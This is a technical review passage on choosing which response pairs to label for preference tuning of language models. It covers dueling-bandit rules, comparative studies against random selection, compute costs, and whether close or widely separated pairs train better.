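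Das and colleagues report significant improvements over random selection in both the learned reward and the tuned policy with GPT-2 on film reviews. They report similar policy improvements with Gemma-2B on Anthropic-HH.

### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options each time and sees only which one wins. For language models, the options are responses to a prompt.

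Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, let the learner choose the prompt too. They estimate upper and lower confidence bounds on each response's chance of beating a randomly chosen response, then pick the prompt with the largest difference between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses.

Suppose the intervals for one prompt's two responses are 0.6–0.9 and 0.5–0.7. The difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If another prompt has intervals of 0.7–0.8 and 0.1–0.6, the difference is only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the rule selects the first prompt. The second prompt has the widest interval, 0.1–0.6, but its width doesn't matter because that response is clearly worse than the alternative.

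On the chosen prompt, the rule compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random one. Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T if the reward and the chance of beating a random response are both smooth in a technical sense. Das and colleagues object that random opponents waste labels and that this type of assumption is restrictive.

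A language model also learns nothing from comparing a response with a random string of words, because the choice is too easy. Mehta and colleagues therefore use DPO for language models and estimate the policy's uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They report gains of over 13% relative to baseline methods in tests that included GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B.

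Several other bandit rules choose only the pair, taking the prompt as given.

- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one plausible reward model at random, for example a member of an ensemble, and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws again until a reward model favours a different response, and compares the two.
- **The max-min lower-confidence rule** considers only responses that could still be the best. For each one, it finds the opponent against which the lower confidence bound on its win probability is lowest. It picks the response for which this worst case is highest, and compares it with that opponent.
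- **The maximum-uncertainty rule**, also called infomax, picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the plausible reward models.

An invented ensemble of two reward models shows how the rules differ. The models assign these rewards to four responses:

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 3 | 2 |
| X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Y | 0 | −4 |
| Z | −4 | 0 |

Double Thompson sampling compares W with X, because one model ranks W highest and the other ranks X highest. If the lower of the two predictions is the confidence bound, the max-min rule picks the same pair. W's lowest predicted chance of winning is 38%, against X, and X's is 27%, against W. The maximum-uncertainty rule compares Y with Z, because the predicted chance that Y wins is 98% under one model and 2% under the other. Both models rank Y and Z below W and X, so that label can't change which response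 the learner ranks highest.

### A large saving with best-of-100

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared two of these rules with simpler ones. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the rule being tested picked two. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro labeled each pair, with Bradley-Terry noise. Two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time, as expected if the better response wins about 74% of comparisons. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated an ensemble of ten small reward networks.

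Gemini Nano was never tuned. In the test, it generated 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the learned reward model picked one response per prompt. The Gemini Pro judge then compared that response with one ordinary response from Gemini Nano.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate averaged over five runs. It matched the result of labeling 30,000 randomly sampled pairs with about a tenth as many labels. The maximum-uncertainty rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor.

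They also tested Boltzmann sampling, which uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted rewards. It was the best rule tested that didn't use uncertainty estimates, but double Thompson sampling did much better. On one prompt, the judge preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but reward models trained with either rule at times favoured the second. With double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's confidence interval still included the right answer, and further labels corrected the mistake. The reward model trained with Boltzmann sampling never corrected it.

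In a separate comparison after 40,000 labels, the single reward model and the ensemble had similar log-loss on individual labels, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly, which depends on how its errors are related. A developer who checked only held-out log-likelihood on individual labels would have missed this advantage, which made the ensemble useful for selection.

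### The best response and the best training data

Double Thompson sampling suits best-of-100 because the output always comes from the top of the reward model's ranking, so confusing two excellent responses can change the output but confusing two poor ones doesn't. DPO instead uses each label to raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's, and these changes carry over to other prompts.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 5, 4.8 and 1. To find the best one, a learner has to compare the first two, although the better response wins only 55% of such comparisons and choosing it gains only 0.2. If the same comparison is used to train a policy with DPO, the label is wrong 45% of the time, and training makes a good response less likely whichever one loses. When the first response is compared with the third, the label is right 98% of the time, and training then makes a poor response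 less likely. This is useful if the policy still writes responses like the third, but much less useful if it no longer does.

Many bandit rules also try to avoid poor options during learning because the learner may be serving real users, but a poor response costs no more than a good one when a paid judge reads it. The tenfold saving with best-of-100 is therefore weak evidence that double Thompson sampling picks good comparisons for DPO.

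### Changing which responses the policy generates

A selection rule can only choose responses that are in the candidate pool. If a policy writes an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, a pool of 100 responses has about a 1% chance of containing one. So developers can also change how they sample responses for the pool.

One reason to do so is that DPO and the objective J give pairs different weights. For a pair of responses sampled from the policy, let Δ* be the true reward gap, Δ the gap in implicit reward, and G the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Up to constant factors, the two directions of change are

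steepest improvement in J: average of (Δ* − Δ) · G

DPO's expected update: average of (σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ)) · G

Both correct errors in the same direction on each pair, but σ is flat at wide gaps, so DPO corrects errors there more weakly. For small errors, DPO multiplies each pair's contribution by the label variance p(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ). A developer can cancel this factor by sampling pairs more often in proportion to

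1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

Relative to tied pairs, pairs with a predicted gap of 2 then appear 2.4 times as often as they would in ordinary sampling. The three terms also give a way to generate such pairs. Some pairs are two ordinary responses from the policy. The others have one response from a version of the policy tilted towards high implicit reward and one from a version tilted towards low implicit reward. The high-reward version moves further from the reference model, and the low-reward version moves back towards it.

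PILAF (Feng and colleagues, 2025) changes how responses are sampled to align the gradient of the loss with the true objective. The alignment is only approximate when the implicit reward is far from the true reward, as it may be early in training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) groups PILAF with methods that aim to make training converge faster.

Another option is to add an exploration bonus to online DPO, which collects labels on the current policy's responses in every round. One version adds to the DPO loss a small multiple of the average log-probability that the policy gives to the reference model's responses. Minimising this loss makes those responses less likely unless labellers prefer them, so the policy produces more responses that the reference model rarely would. The next round of labels then shows whether these are good. The bonus has to be small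 because many responses that the reference model rarely produces are bad.

### Sampling repeatedly from the tuned policy

The choice of responses can also change which policy training converges to, even with unlimited labels. Chen, He and colleagues analyse this for identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited labels, IPO produces the policy

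π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. A response's final probability therefore depends on its opponents.

Suppose people prefer response 1 to each of responses 2 and 3 in 55% of comparisons, and always prefer response 2 to response 3. Response 1 beats both of the others, but if all three appear equally often as opponents, and a response wins half the time against itself, response 1's average win rate is 0.53 and response 2's is 0.65. With a neutral reference model, the policy then gives response 2 the highest probability. If 95% of the opponents are responses 1 and 2 in equal numbers, the averages become 0.53 and 0.50, and response 1 gets the highest probability. Chen, He and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution gives it the highest probability,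 but that no fixed distribution does so for every set of preferences.

When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sampling of opponents can affect how strongly the policy favours the better of two responses, but can't reverse their order. For example, suppose two good responses have true rewards of 2 and 1, many poor ones have rewards of −4, and β is 0.1. Against poor opponents, both good responses win over 99% of the time, so the policy makes the better one only 1.04 times as likely as the other. If the opponents are the two good responses, their average win rates are 0.62 and 0.38, and the better one becomes ten times as likely. Sampling from a well-tuned policy is more like the second case. It makes the policy favour the better of two good responses more strongly, but also makes its output less varied.

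The effect can compound over several rounds, because developers sometimes replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. The KL penalty then no longer keeps the policy near its starting point. In this example, each round multiplies the ratio by ten, so after three rounds the better response is 1,000 times as likely as the other, even though the true rewards never changed. If developers keep the original reference model, the ratio stays at ten.

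Chen, He and colleagues prove that this kind of loop can collapse onto a few responses. When preferences are cyclic, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can keep oscillating instead. The risk is greatest when updates are aggressive and most responses come from the current policy. The researchers also identify settings that guarantee convergence and find similar behaviour in DPO. They report that experiments on real preference data are consistent with the theory.

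A collapse in response diversity also undermines selection, because comparing two nearly identical responses provides almost no information. Win rate may not reveal the problem, since it is usually calculated from only one response per prompt. A team that repeatedly selects pairs from its own policy therefore needs to measure how much the responses to each prompt differ.

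## Selection rules tested against random sampling

Researchers who propose a selection rule usually test it against random selection in one or two settings they chose themselves. Two studies from 2026 made broader comparisons and reached opposite conclusions. Melikidze and colleagues (2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) tested nine ways of choosing pairs, and two new rules led to much better text than random selection did. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one well-known rule on four policies with six judges and found no consistent benefit over random selection.

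### One pair per prompt from thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues had thirty models of 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters answer each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Each answer followed a randomly chosen instruction to be truthful, honest or helpful, which added variety. The candidate pool therefore held both excellent and very poor answers to the same prompt.

The ensemble that estimated rewards had 20 small networks on top of a frozen public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. Because that model had already learned from other preference labels, the selection rules started with better reward estimates than they would in a field that no public reward model covers well. The researchers retrained the ensemble after every 64 prompts and used Qwen3-235B as the judge.

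Every active rule starts from an interval for each response's reward. The interval is the ensemble's average prediction plus or minus c standard deviations, with c set to 1 or 2. Maximum uncertainty, double Thompson sampling and the max-min lower-confidence rule came from earlier work on dueling bandits. The two new rules are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality.

- **Double reverse Thompson sampling** draws a random value from each response's interval and picks the response with the highest value. It then draws fresh values and picks the response with the lowest, repeating this second draw if it gets the same response again.
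- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the highest optimistic win probability, σ(top of A's interval − bottom of B's interval). Since σ rises with its argument, the rule normally pairs the response whose interval reaches highest with the one whose interval reaches lowest.

Suppose the ensemble gives these invented estimates for four responses:

| Response | Estimated reward | Interval |
|---|---|---|
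| P | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Q | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| R | −1.0 | −3.0 to 1.0 |
| S | −2.0 | −2.5 to −1.5 |

Double Thompson sampling compares P with Q, because no value drawn for R or S can be the highest. The maximum-uncertainty rule compares R with S, because R's predicted chance of beating S ranges from 18% to 97%. DeltaUCB compares P with R. Double reverse Thompson sampling compares P with S about 66% of the time and otherwise compares a different pair of one strong and one weak response.

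The study also included rules that ignore the ensemble. One picks two responses at random. Another, the Qwen pairing, always pairs Qwen 3 32B's answer with Qwen 3 0.6B's and counts the 32B answer as the winner.

### Gains in text and in preference classification

The researchers trained a DPO policy and a separate reward model on the pairs each rule selected, starting both from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Before training, the policy averaged 0.506 on the four text benchmarks, and the reward model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

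| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain in average text score | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Maximum uncertainty | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Max-min lower confidence | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen pairing | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
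| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The maximum-uncertainty rule beat random selection by 0.019 on RewardBench 2, just within the 0.02 margin that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. On generated text, where they disregard differences below 0.008, the rule gained only about a third as much as random selection.

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection on both measures, although it had needed only a tenth as many labels in the best-of-100 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues. It found strong responses, as intended, with winners averaging 4.86 and losers 4.58 on the judge's scale of 1 to 5. With double reverse Thompson sampling, winners averaged 4.75 and losers 1.97.

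The Qwen pairing produced the best text of any rule but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor performance to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model may fit such labels by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which is little help in ranking answers from other models. An 8-billion-parameter policy can still improve by becoming more like a model four times its size.

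Double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB beat random selection on both measures in this table, but only the advantage in generated text remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The average text gains were 0.114 for double reverse Thompson sampling and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random selection. Their average RewardBench 2 scores were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single reported run with random selection.

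The way the researchers tuned the rules may explain the drop. For each active rule, they tried 12 combinations of ensemble settings and kept the one that scored best on the text benchmarks and, separately, the one that scored best on RewardBench 2. The best of 12 noisy scores tends to be too high, and random selection had no such settings to tune. For both new rules, the best settings for text also differed from the best settings for RewardBench 2. The two gains in a table row may therefore come from two separate sets of labels, whereas a team with one labelling budget can collect only one.

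The 0.02 threshold also looks too low for comparing single runs, because the RewardBench 2 score of double reverse Thompson sampling had a standard deviation of 0.025 across the five seeds.

### The weight of one benchmark

Scores on AlpacaEval 2, the win-rate benchmark, changed much more than scores on the other three text benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for 51% of the gain from double reverse Thompson sampling, 58% of the gain from each of DeltaUCB and the Qwen pairing, and 42% of the gain from random selection. The average gain on the other three benchmarks is 0.083 for double reverse Thompson sampling, 0.077 for the Qwen pairing, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. The Qwen pairing therefore leads double reverse Thompson sampling only when AlpacaEval 2 is included. The two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, lead random selection with or without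 it.

Most of the remaining advantage over random selection comes from TruthfulQA. In the five-seed runs, the new rules also did better than random selection on school mathematics, but they did worse on instruction following, where they raised the score by 0.025 and 0.017, compared with 0.028 for random selection.

### How many labels the gains required

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either new rule wrote better text than policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by any of the dueling bandit rules.

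Reward models improved more gradually. They needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the RewardBench 2 score from a complete dataset without active selection, which is about one third fewer pairs. Random selection also did well, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that variety matters more for training a reward model than the size of the quality gap. The averages over five seeds make even the one-third reduction doubtful.

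### Other prompts and other training algorithms

The researchers repeated the comparison on three more sets of prompts. The table gives each rule's score minus the score from random selection on the same prompts, with the text score first and the RewardBench 2 score second.

| Prompts | Double reverse Thompson | DeltaUCB | Maximum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 60,000 | +0.081 / +0.034 | +0.074 / +0.061 | −0.030 / +0.019 |
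| Skywork, 80,000 | +0.068 / +0.033 | +0.062 / +0.039 | −0.021 / +0.021 |
| Both sets combined, 140,000 | +0.047 / +0.040 | +0.064 / +0.023 | −0.026 / +0.031 |
| Tulu 3, 272,000 | +0.055 / −0.012 | +0.062 / +0.023 | −0.032 / −0.054 |

The new rules improved the generated text on all four sets by several times the threshold, while the maximum-uncertainty rule made it worse on all four. The maximum-uncertainty rule's RewardBench 2 scores were slightly higher than random selection's on three sets and clearly lower on Tulu 3, so it isn't a reliable way to train a better classifier either.

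For reward models, the source of the responses mattered more than the choice of pair. The Skywork dataset includes response pairs that its developers curated for training reward models, and these raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.377. On the same prompts, with responses from the thirty models, the best selection rule raised the score by 0.325 and required a judge to score all thirty responses.

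Melikidze and colleagues also replaced DPO with IPO and with SimPO, a method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so longer responses get no automatic advantage or penalty. The gains in average text score on the UltraFeedback prompts were:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
| Maximum uncertainty | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
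| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| Qwen pairing | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

Random selection nearly caught up with the new rules under both IPO and SimPO. Only double reverse Thompson sampling under IPO led by clearly more than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.011 for IPO and 0.015 for SimPO. The new rules still did better with fewer labels, because they approached their best scores much sooner than random selection, which needed the large dataset.

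Random pairs with SimPO beat every rule with DPO, so changing the training algorithm raised the average more than choosing better pairs did, without requiring extra labels. But about three quarters of that SimPO gain comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three benchmarks, double reverse Thompson sampling with DPO is still ahead, at 0.083 against 0.057 for random pairs with SimPO.

In the worst result in the table, training broke down when IPO used pairs selected by the maximum-uncertainty rule, and the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

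### Random pairs from the policy itself

Oh and colleagues studied selection when a single policy writes all the candidate responses. They used online DPO, updating the policy after each batch of labels. They tested four policies, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, each already fine-tuned on preferred responses. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic-HH and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each of the three tasks.

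Oh and colleagues compared random selection with the two-stage rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which selects pairs by entropy and then by the gap in implicit reward. Both methods received the same number of labels. The judges that provided the labels ranged from a small DeBERTa reward model, which a policy can easily exploit, to GPT-5. Because each judge also measured the tuned policy's win rate against its starting point, Oh and colleagues separately measured the average change in accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, which did not depend on the judge. They ran every setting with three random seeds.

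The table shows a selection of the results, with random selection first and the active rule second.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random / active | Change in benchmark accuracy (points), random / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 86% / 79% | +0.1 / +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85% / 66% | +0.5 / +0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% / 49% | +0.1 / +0.1 |
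| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62% / 64% | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 55% / 76% | −9.6 / +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 79% / 97% | −12.4 / −0.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 81% / 44% | +1.1 / −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53% / 56% | −9.6 / −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. The active rule led by no more than two percentage points in four of the other ten. It led by more in the remaining six, but some of the random runs there had deteriorated badly, lowering the random runs' average benchmark accuracy by more than nine points.

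In one of these failures, with Gemma-2B and the safety reward model Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate as judged by Beaver had risen above 70%, possibly because an empty reply cannot be harmful. A team that tracked only this win rate would have thought training was going well.

The main evidence that selection can help comes from Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With the two weaker judges, the model lost 9.6 and 12.4 points of accuracy under random selection and almost nothing under the active rule. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rule may make training more stable in fragile settings, but their figures rest on very few failures. Three runs would produce an average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 if two barely changed and one lost about 28 points. On this reading, about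 six of the 81 random runs collapsed, compared with three of the 81 active ones, and a difference that small could easily be chance. On UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the active rule retained slightly more benchmark accuracy on all three harmlessness policies but had lower win rates. This may be because its policies changed less during training.

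The large labelling budget may also have favoured random selection. The reported training settings imply about 10,000 labels per run, whereas Muldrew and colleagues measured their gains after 128 to 768 labels. Oh and colleagues compare the policies only at the end of training, so a rule that sped up learning at first but was later overtaken would look useless in their results.

Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, on prompts from two datasets, with policies no larger than 7 billion parameters. Rules that select for variety might do better, and the result may not carry over to much larger policies. The study used no human judges.

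### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is in the candidate pools. In the thirty-model pool, the winners of random pairs averaged 4.52 on the judge's scale and the losers averaged 3.56, a gap of 0.96. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a gap of 3.32, so a selection rule could find pairs with much wider gaps than random sampling did. One small policy's responses to the same prompt probably vary much less in quality.

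Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect of variety by running double reverse Thompson sampling on smaller pools.

| Models in the pool | Gain in average text score |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

The rule gained less from the 15 largest models alone than random selection gained from the full pool. It did far better with ten models of very different sizes. The experiment did not test random selection on the smaller pools, so it shows that the rule needs a varied pool, but not whether the rule still beats random selection without one.

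Double reverse Thompson sampling, DeltaUCB and the rule that Oh and colleagues tested all favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which is useful only if the two responses really do differ in quality. The rules estimate quality differently, however. The first two use an ensemble built on a strong reward model and explicitly allow for uncertainty. The third uses the policy's implicit reward, which is unreliable early in training. Selecting pairs by implicit reward had already done worse than random selection on Llama-2 in tests by Lin and colleagues.

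Random selection was a stronger baseline in the on-policy experiments. Random pairs from the policy itself are already hard to improve on in the theory of Han and colleagues, whereas two random responses from thirty other models often differ in ways that matter little for the policy. Oh and colleagues similarly argue that on-policy candidates already provide a strong training signal. They add that modern pretrained models mostly need a change of style, for which a broad sample is enough.

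We can't tell from these two studies how much each difference contributes, because all three changed at once. Testing DeltaUCB with on-policy responses, and the implicit-reward rule with the thirty-model pool, would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the candidates. For now, the results favour gap-seeking rules when many different models supply the responses, and random selection when a single policy supplies them.

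### Active selection in simulated control tasks

Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared active with random selection in a setting closer to the original work on robots and games (*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). They trained small reward networks on comparisons of movement clips from 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each run started with 8 labeled pairs and added 60 more from a pool of 150,000. A program labeled the pairs using the true reward, with about 5–15% of the labels wrong.

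Zhou and Biyik selected comparisons by mutual information, as in BALD. This rule requires a set of plausible reward models, and they compared five ways to obtain that set. Their method restricts the network's parameters to 200 directions, keeps a normal distribution over positions along them, and updates that distribution after each label with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking uncertain quantities. They scored each method by the normalised area under the curve of held-out log-likelihood, which is higher when the model learns quickly and when the final model is good.

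| Source of plausible reward models | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around the trained parameters) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter in 200 directions | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection had a statistically significant advantage for three of the five methods and helped the ensemble most. But improving the reward model helped more here than improving the choice of labels. With active selection for both, the Kalman filter scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, and selection contributed only 0.01 of the Kalman filter's score. The Kalman filter with randomly selected comparisons would therefore still beat the ensemble with actively selected ones by about 0.04.

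The benefit of active selection also depended on the selection score. When Zhou and Biyik replaced mutual information with label entropy or with Christiano and colleagues' simpler disagreement score, active selection no longer helped either of the two most accurate methods.

The differences in preference prediction also did not lead to differences in behaviour. The researchers used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded data, and all five active methods produced policies of similar quality. These policies performed as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

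In this study, active selection showed its advantage with artificial labels. When Zhou and Biyik trained on labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted held-out preferences well. They attribute this to differences in taste among the workers, because their method assumes that a single annotator gives all the labels.

### The computing cost of selection

Oh and colleagues found that active selection took 20.2 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection on an Nvidia H200 processor. The extra time went into generating a larger pool of candidates and calculating the entropies and reward gaps.

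The 172 extra seconds cost about 14 cents, assuming a price of $3 per processor-hour. If an expert charges a dollar per label, saving one label would pay for the extra time in about seven cycles. In these experiments, however, the rule brought no consistent gain.

Melikidze and colleagues used most of their compute to generate responses. Thirty answers to each of 60,000 prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, while scoring pairs and retraining the ensemble took 32. Random selection needs only two answers per prompt, which would take 40 GPU-hours on average. Their method therefore used about 592 more GPU-hours than random selection would, or about 36 GPU-seconds per label, which costs 3 cents at the same assumed price.

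Active selection looks more favorable if the project stops early. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 actively selected pairs would take about 105 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for 60,000 random pairs, but would require 50,000 fewer labels. The ten-model pool would cut the number of responses by a further two thirds, but the text gain would be 0.090 instead of 0.112.

Selection takes less computing time when the candidates already exist. Zhou and Biyik report that in the control tasks, where the clips came from recorded data, active selection increased the running time of the Kalman filter method from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes. Sampling the last layer's parameters took 572 minutes even with random selection, so the choice of uncertainty estimate affected running time far more than the decision to select actively.

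## Close pairs or clearly unequal pairs

Studies disagree about whether it is better to label pairs of responses that are nearly tied or pairs that are clearly unequal. Melikidze and colleagues produced their best text with rules designed to select pairs with a wide gap in quality. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, got their best results with pairs that the policy could barely distinguish. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure the gap using the policy's own predictions and others use a judge's ratings.

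### The smallest predicted gaps

Yang and colleagues tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, first by supervised fine-tuning (training the model to reproduce given responses) and then by DPO. The tuned model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. PairRM, a public reward model, labelled the pairs that each rule selected.

The researchers tested the choice of pair and the choice of prompt separately. In the first test, they chose the pair with the smallest or largest gap in implicit reward for each prompt, while the baseline used the first two responses. In the second, each prompt had one arbitrary pair, and they ranked these pairs by the same gap across all prompts. PairRM and GPT-4 each compared the tuned policies' answers on AlpacaEval 2 with answers from GPT-4.

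In both tests, selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps worked better than random selection, and selecting those with the largest gaps worked worse. In the second test, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest predicted gaps to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels, policies trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps kept improving, while those trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined.

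Yang and colleagues interpret the predicted gap in two ways, because a DPO policy is both a classifier and a writer. For the classifier, the gap measures confidence, so the rule selects the pairs it is least sure about. For the writer, the gap measures how far tuning has already changed the policy's treatment of the pair. This follows from writing the gap as

predicted gap = β · [ log(π(A | x)/π(B | x)) − log(π₀(A | x)/π₀(B | x)) ]

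The gap is zero when the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same under the policy π and the reference model π₀. A large gap means tuning has already changed this ratio a lot, so the responses probably resemble earlier training data.

To check the first interpretation, the researchers measured how often the policy's predicted winner matched PairRM's choice.

| What the rule chose | Accuracy on the smallest gaps | Accuracy on the largest gaps |
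|---|---|---|
| The pair within each prompt | 55.04% | 63.10% |
| Prompts, each with an arbitrary pair | 54.06% | 60.72% |

The policy did little better than guessing on pairs with the smallest predicted gaps, as expected. But it was also wrong on more than a third of the pairs with the largest gaps, so a large predicted gap was a poor sign that one response was really better.

The evidence for the second interpretation is weaker. Sets of pairs with wider predicted gaps tended to have a larger KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, but the trend was rough. Some trend would appear anyway, because both measures use the same log-probability ratios.

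### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. They tuned Tulu 3 8B SFT with DPO on pairs in which even the chosen response came from a small model. With chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, the tuned model averaged 0.4 points higher than the official Tulu 3 DPO model, which was trained on much better chosen responses. With chosen responses from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 5.5 points, although that Llama model is worse at mathematics than Tulu 3 8B SFT was before tuning.

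DPO raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, so the policy can learn how the two differ, whereas imitating the Llama model would have made it worse at mathematics. For example, if the weaker model makes more arithmetic errors, training pushes the policy towards making fewer, even if both models make more than the policy does.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found direct support for this in mathematical reasoning. They built pairs from two small models, s1-7B and s1-3B, and always counted the larger model's response as the winner. Supervised fine-tuning on the s1-7B responses made the policy, Nemotron-8B, worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

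They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and drew the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. A language model rated the logical flow between reasoning steps on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average difference within pairs grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with Nemotron-49B. The policy's mathematics scores barely changed, but its scores on science and coding tasks, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. Since the rejected responses stayed the same, the chosen ones got better as the gap widened, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of better chosen responses.

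Another experiment, by Lee and colleagues, complicates the hypothesis. They took responses from one model, Nemotron-4B, and paired them in all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Tuning raised the policy's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and even pairs that preferred an incorrect answer to a correct one helped. The researchers conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Alternatively, training on these responses may help a little whichever one the label favours. A run with randomly assigned labels would distinguish the two explanations.

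### Predicted gaps, true gaps and noisy judges

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, but got the opposite result from Yang and colleagues. They divided the dataset's labelled pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each group. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were highest after training on the pairs with the widest gaps and lowest after training on the closest pairs.

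The two results are compatible because the first study measured the gap between responses with the policy's implicit reward and the second used a judge's ratings. A policy may predict a tie only because it hasn't yet learned an obvious difference between the responses, and labeling such a pair is much more useful than labeling a true tie.

DPO's expected update makes this precise. For a given pair, it is proportional to

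push = (probability that the judge picks A) − σ(predicted gap)

A positive push widens the predicted gap in A's favour. The table compares a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model with one who always picks the better response. The gaps are invented, and a negative true gap means B is better.

| Predicted gap | True gap | Push with a Bradley-Terry judge | Push with a perfectly consistent judge |
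|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.68 | −0.95 |

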